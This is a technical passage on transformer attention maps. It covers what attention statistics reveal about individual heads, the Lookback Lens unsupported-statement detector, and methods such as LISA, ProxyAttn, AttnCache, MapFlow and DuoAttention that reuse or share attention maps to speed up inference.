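Mamba language models have no attention mechanism, but we can still compute their influence profiles from the Jacobian. The profiles of four Mamba models agreed with the shared attention profile of the 67 models at 0.42 to 0.47, close to the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's influence profile on the same documents. A large part of the shared attention profile must therefore come from the text and the task of predicting it. We can't infer from it how a model's heads divide the work, since models without heads have a similar profile.

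Even both profiles together leave the roles of heads open. Consider two hypothetical models, each with two heads reading three tokens:

| Marginal attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Model B, head 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

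The three tokens receive attention of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 in both models, and every head has the same total. But the heads of model A divide the first two tokens between them, while the heads of model B attend identically. The Jacobian result supports using attention, summed over all heads and weighted by value norm, to estimate roughly and with little compute which tokens influence later predictions. It doesn't support using a single head's attention map this way.

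### Detectors built on attention statistics

A statistic can also be useful for predicting what a model will do without measuring influence at all. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention to detect statements that a source document doesn't support. For each head, at each token the model writes, they compare the average weight on a token of the source with the average weight on a token the model has already written:

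$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{source}} + \bar{A}_{\text{written}}}$$

A linear classifier takes each head's ratio, averaged over a passage, and learns from labelled examples which combinations of ratios accompany unsupported statements. It did about as well as a detector that uses the model's hidden states.

A head can have a high ratio while taking almost nothing from the source. A head with even attention has a ratio of 0.5. Suppose another head, after a source of 100 tokens and 20 tokens written by the model, puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token as a sink and spreads the rest evenly over the written tokens. If the first token counts as part of the source, the average weight is 0.009 per source token and 0.005 per written token. The ratio is then 0.64, although the head puts no weight on the rest of the source.

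The ratio can still be useful to a classifier. If the head stops using its sink whenever the model starts to invent things, the ratio will change, and the classifier can learn from that change whatever its cause. But the head may be responding to the same lack of relevant material that leads the model to invent things, in which case switching the head off would not make the model do so less often.

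The classifier's coefficients are no more reliable as a guide to individual heads. If two heads always have the same ratio as each other, coefficients of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Which head appears to matter then depends on how the classifier was fitted, much as different attention weights can give the same output. The heads that carry the signal can also differ between models, as they did for the 2026 detector *LEMON*.

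To find out whether such heads help keep a model faithful to its source, researchers would have to change where the heads attend, or switch them off, and count the unsupported statements the model then makes. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they switched off retrieval heads and tested whether models could still find facts in a text.

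## Using attention statistics to speed up inference

Engineers can use attention statistics to speed up inference without knowing what the heads do. If two layers compute nearly the same attention maps, engineers can compute one map, use it in both layers and check whether the model still gives good answers. Even if it does, that result alone may not show what the heads do.

### Where the time and memory go

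A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, fills the key-value cache and produces the first new token. This phase is slow for long prompts because the model compares all the tokens with one another. During decoding, the model writes one token at a time, and at every step it loads its parameters and the entire cache from memory. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill as limited mainly by computation and decoding as limited mainly by memory.

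The key-value cache can take up more memory than the model's parameters. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 entries each for every token. At two bytes per entry, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 17 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with about 14 GB for the parameters.

Reusing an attention map speeds up attention more than it speeds up the whole layer. The head no longer has to compute queries, keys, scores or the softmax, but it still has to compute its values and multiply them by the map, and the feed-forward network takes as long as before. In *AttnCache*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2025) timed one layer of Llama-3-8B with and without a ready-made map. Attention time fell by two thirds, from 482 to 156 milliseconds, but the time for the whole layer fell by only a quarter, from 1,312 to 986 milliseconds. Computing the map had taken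 88 milliseconds, so most of the saving came from skipping the queries and keys and the step that encodes position in them. The inputs were short sentences, and the map takes up a larger share of the computing time as inputs get longer.

### Sharing maps between layers

The 2021 paper *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* measured how similar two maps A and B are by

$$S(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\lvert A_{ij}-B_{ij}\rvert$$

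where T is the number of tokens. If two heads give four tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, the inner sum is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.9. Each head was compared with its closest match in the layer before. In the larger BERT, the best of a layer's 16 heads typically scored around 0.8, the fifth from the bottom around 0.6, and the worst below 0.5.

This similarity depends on the training data. A small BERT trained on random data had less similar layers than one trained on Wikipedia, whichever kind of text the researchers used to measure it.

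They then trained models from scratch in which some layers, including six of the 12 in the smaller BERT, reused attention maps from an earlier layer. With 10% less computation, this BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a sentence-inference task, fell from 85.32% to 85.27%, and its F1 score on SQuAD questions fell from 89.9 to 89.6. Translation scores also barely changed. An image model's accuracy on ImageNet fell more, from 84.5% to 83.6%, although its layers had been more similar than BERT's, so the similarity score was a poor guide to the loss. The reported speed-ups, such as 15% on texts of 4,000 tokens, are for training steps.

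A model trained with shared attention maps can learn to do without separate ones. In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether already trained Llama models tolerate sharing. They first averaged the heads in each layer and compared the layers' attention from the last prompt token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was around 0.1 or less for most pairs of layers and below 0.05 for neighbouring layers. Leaving out the first token hardly changed the result for neighbours.

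Layers with the same average attention map can have very different heads. For example, if head 1 attends to the previous token and head 2 to the first token in one layer, and these roles are swapped in the next, the averages are identical. Copying the first layer's maps to the second by head number would then give both heads the wrong map. When Mu and colleagues compared heads with the same number in neighbouring layers of LLaMA3-8B, the divergence was about 0.2, no better than for random pairs. Matching each head with its closest counterpart reduced the divergence to below 0.1 in most layers.

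Their method, LISA, therefore has two trained parts. A small network mixes the previous layer's scores across heads, so that each head can draw on the ones most like it. A second part computes a correction from shortened queries and keys:

$$A_{\Delta} = \frac{Q_{\text{short}}\,K_{\text{short}}^{T}}{\sqrt{r}}$$

Here r is 20, compared with the usual 128 entries per head. The network combines the correction with the old scores before the softmax. A LISA layer thus still computes attention scores of its own, only more cheaply. Mu and colleagues tested the parts separately in 21 of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, training each version on a billion tokens:

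| Test | Original (%) | Direct copying | Alignment only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 80.7 | 56.9 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 80.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.2 | 0.0 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 56.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 51.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 26.8 |

Mu and colleagues report that LISA cuts redundant attention computation in 53% to 84% of layers and raises throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by up to 19.5%, 32.3% and 40.1% in three models. The versions with the most sharing achieve these gains, but they also lose the most accuracy. In the next table, "performance kept" is the average share of the original score across 12 benchmarks, after training on 4.2 billion tokens.

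| Model | Layers with LISA | Throughput gain (%) | Performance kept (%) | Maths, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 17 of 32 | 10.1 | 96.8 | 51.7 → 45.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 27 of 32 | 19.5 | 88.4 | 51.7 → 31.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 17 of 32 | 17.7 | 97.3 | 14.2 → 13.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 21 of 32 | 32.3 | 87.4 | 14.2 → 10.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 22 of 40 | 32.2 | 96.4 | 24.0 → 21.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 26 of 40 | 40.1 | 90.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

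The averages overstate how much performance is kept, because random guessing on PIQA, which has two options per question, would earn 62% of LLaMA3-8B's score. Much of the throughput gain comes from saving memory, since shorter keys leave room to process more requests at once. When the number of simultaneous requests was fixed, the LLaMA3-8B version with 27 LISA layers was only 8% to 11% faster.

Mu and colleagues found that the early layers of trained models are especially sensitive to copied attention maps. But the Reuse Transformers shared maps from the second layer onwards with little loss in performance. Early layers can learn to work with shared maps, so the sensitivity must come at least partly from how a model was trained.

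### One ranking of tokens for all heads

On a long text, most attention weights are close to zero, and a model can skip them if it can locate them in advance. *ProxyAttn* locates them with one ranking shared by many heads. It averages the heads' queries and keys, computes scores from the averages, and ranks blocks of the text by their highest score. It uses the averages only to choose blocks, and each head then computes its own attention weights inside the blocks it keeps. One average is enough for a Llama model's 32 heads, while a Qwen model needs about four.

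It is surprising that averaging queries and keys across heads works. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 query heads share eight sets of keys. Multiplying the average query by the average key combines all 256 pairings of a query head with a set of keys, but the model uses only 32 of them. Either the heads' keys have enough in common for the other 224 pairings to be harmless, or choosing blocks doesn't require accurate scores.

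Heads also differ in how many blocks they need. ProxyAttn computes real attention for the last few queries of each head and counts how many blocks it takes to hold, say, 95% of the weight. Suppose the shared ranking is A, B, C, D. A head with weights of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 keeps only A, and one with 0.40, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.04 keeps the first three. But a head that puts 0.96 on D also needs only one block, and it would be given A instead. The method fails for heads like this, so its success suggests that they are rare or don't matter much on the tasks tested.

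The main test of ProxyAttn was RULER, a set of artificial search and tracking tasks with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The Llama model scored 90.2 on average when it skipped 69% of the attention map, compared with 89.5 for full attention. The Qwen model fell from 87.9 to 87.3 when it skipped 61%. Averaged over two collections of more realistic tasks, both models did slightly better than with full attention. ProxyAttn made attention up to 10.3 times as fast at 256,000 tokens and the whole prefill up to 2.4 times as fast at 128,000. It does not speed up decoding, which still used full attention. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prefill took 44 seconds instead of 92, but the RULER score at 128,000 tokens dropped from 65.0 to 62.2.

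Heads still overlapped substantially after the sinks were removed and the remaining weights rescaled. This test was needed because shared sinks could produce much of this agreement by making every head rank the first token highly.

### Taking maps from other texts

AttnCache reuses the attention maps of one sentence for another. It stores the maps of many sentences and trains a small network to turn each sentence into 128 numbers, so that sentences with similar maps and lengths end up close together. For each new sentence, it looks up the nearest stored one. If the match is close enough, the model uses the stored sentence's maps in every layer and computes only the value vectors afresh.

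In Llama-3-8B, this made inference 1.21 times as fast on average across seven sentence-similarity tests, while the correlation with human ratings fell from 71.9 to 69.6 out of 100. Two older methods that share maps between layers made inference 1.42 and 1.49 times as fast, but their correlations fell to about 47, which fits what Mu and colleagues found when they copied maps without alignment.

On mathematics questions from MMLU, Song and colleagues report a 1.6-fold speed-up on a graphics processor "with negligible accuracy loss". The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/115, so the test probably had 115 questions, and the differences in accuracy correspond to one to three questions. A test this small couldn't reveal a modest loss. On film-review sentiment, BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point with a 1.18-fold speed-up and by 5.6 points with a 1.34-fold speed-up.

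Song and colleagues' method may work because attention maps match on the template, the first token and the sentence length, with little contribution from the words that differ. In their introductory example, "you should never do it" and "how do you do that?" have similar maps, but both appear inside the template "This sentence: '…' means in one word:", which supplies more than half of the words. The database also comes from the same task as the test sentences. Thornton's GPT-2 experiments also suggest this explanation, since replacing the maps of a few heads at a time with each head's own average did almost no harm.

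AttnCache skips computing the keys, so it leaves nothing in the cache for later tokens to attend to. It therefore suits only tasks that end with prefill, such as classification or choosing one of four answers.

### Passing maps from one model to another

Some services send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so a conversation can move between models. The new model can't use the old one's key-value cache, because its keys and values have different meanings and often different sizes. MapFlow, the system by Jin and colleagues, passes on the attention maps instead. It builds each map of the receiving model as a weighted sum of the sending model's maps in a corresponding layer:

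$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_{h} w_{hi}\,A_h$$

The weights w are learned once for each pair of models and don't depend on the text. Layers are paired from the end, so the last layer of one model corresponds to the last layer of the other. The receiving model computes its first one to three layers normally, since these were the hardest to reconstruct. Unlike AttnCache, it still computes keys for decoding, though it can do this later.

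MapFlow keeps only the blocks that hold a chosen share of the attention, because full attention maps would take too much memory. Even so, with one pair of Qwen models, each further stretch of text beyond 12,000 tokens added about 3 GiB of memory when MapFlow kept 70% of the attention and about 13 GiB when it kept 90%.

On conversations, summaries and questions about shorter texts, MapFlow cut the time to the first token by 15% to 20% with little change in quality. Quality fell more noticeably on RULER with 20,000 tokens. The table compares MapFlow with FlexPrefill, a method that skips parts of the receiving model's own attention maps and needs no other model. Scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and times are seconds to the first token.

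| Models | Full score | FlexPrefill score | MapFlow score | Full time | FlexPrefill time | MapFlow time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 1.7B | 0.305 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 14B to 8B | 0.526 | 0.380 | 0.392 | 1.86 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Ministral3, 8B to 3B | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Ministral3, 14B to 8B | 0.550 | 0.406 | 0.481 | 2.41 | 2.17 | 2.16 |

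MapFlow lost between 6% and 25% of the full score. It was less than 2% faster than FlexPrefill, though more accurate for three of the four pairs. Some of the loss may come from compression rather than the change of model. The smallest Ministral model's score fell by 23% when it used its own maps, compressed to 85% of their weight, and by the same proportion with MapFlow at that setting.

The gain for a whole service depends on how much of its running time goes into prefill. In a chain of three models that planned, refined and summarised, MapFlow cut the total running time by at most about 5%, because decoding took up most of the running time.

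The maps transfer even though specific heads generally can't be identified across models. MapFlow requires only a mixture of heads that attends to roughly the same tokens as a given head, rather than a single counterpart, and which tokens matter depends largely on the text, which is the same for both models.

### Giving some heads less memory

A head that attends only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones doesn't need the keys and values in between, so these can be removed from the cache. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divides heads into retrieval heads and streaming heads. Retrieval heads keep the full cache, while streaming heads keep only the first tokens, which serve as sinks, and a window of recent ones. According to *ProxyAttn*, DuoAttention uses optimisation to find the heads for which a window is enough.

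If half the heads of Llama-2-7B were streaming heads that kept 260 tokens each, and the others kept everything, a text of 32,000 tokens would take about 8.5 GB of cache instead of 17. The saving is harder to get when heads share keys and values, because the model can discard a token only if no head in the group needs it. If half of all heads were streaming heads, scattered at random among groups of four, only one group in 16 would consist entirely of them, so in practice one would have to choose streaming heads by group.

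Related methods divide memory in other ways. FastGen profiles heads and discards tokens during decoding, MoA gives each head its own sparse attention pattern, and others set a memory budget for each layer. Another approach rebuilds some heads' keys and values from those of other heads, though the losses were substantial in the models tested.

A fixed division assumes that a head behaves the same way on all text. The per-head profile of marginal attention gives this some support, since it is stable across documents, but it is an average that mostly reflects output size. The assumption fails for the head in Llama-2-7B that attends to a sink on Wikipedia and to many tokens on code. Someone who classified it on Wikipedia would give it a short window, which on code would discard tokens it would otherwise attend to. Skipping blocks during prefill is less risky in this respect, because the blocks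 are chosen separately for each text and the keys stay in the cache.

### What a working shortcut is evidence of

When a shortcut preserves accuracy, the regularity behind it is stable enough to exploit on the tasks tested, but this does not show that two layers do the same job. In pairs of neighbouring layers, Mu and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights for all tokens. In deep layers of LLaMA3-8B, this hardly affected PIQA or MMLU scores. If equal weights are enough, weights copied from the layer below will probably be enough too, whatever that layer computes. He and colleagues dropped half of a larger Llama model's attention layers with little loss of performance, which is another reason to expect this.

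How many layers can use shared attention maps depends on the task. To keep 90% of its performance, LLaMA3-8B needed ordinary attention in its shallow layers for PIQA, in the first half of its layers for MMLU, and in most layers for GSM8K. Testing sharing only on PIQA would therefore suggest that most maps are interchangeable.

A shortcut inspired by a pattern in attention may not use attention itself. *DRAMA* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images by starting from a fully masked answer and filling it in over 64 steps. After the first few steps, attention changed very little from one step to the next for most of the process, which suggested that the model could stop early. But the stopping rule checks whether the text so far contains a valid answer and isn't too repetitive, without using attention. Combined with removing parts of the image that have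 little to do with the question, this rule made the model 18.7 times as fast on average, while accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. Much of the speed-up could come from short answers being ready early, whether or not attention has settled.

Copying attention maps directly from one layer to another reduced LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score to 0%, and aligning the heads with a trained network raised it to 46.5%. The correction was also trained but reached only 0.6% on its own, so extra training alone doesn't explain the recovery. The model's accuracy depends on which head receives which map, even though the average maps of neighbouring layers are nearly the same.
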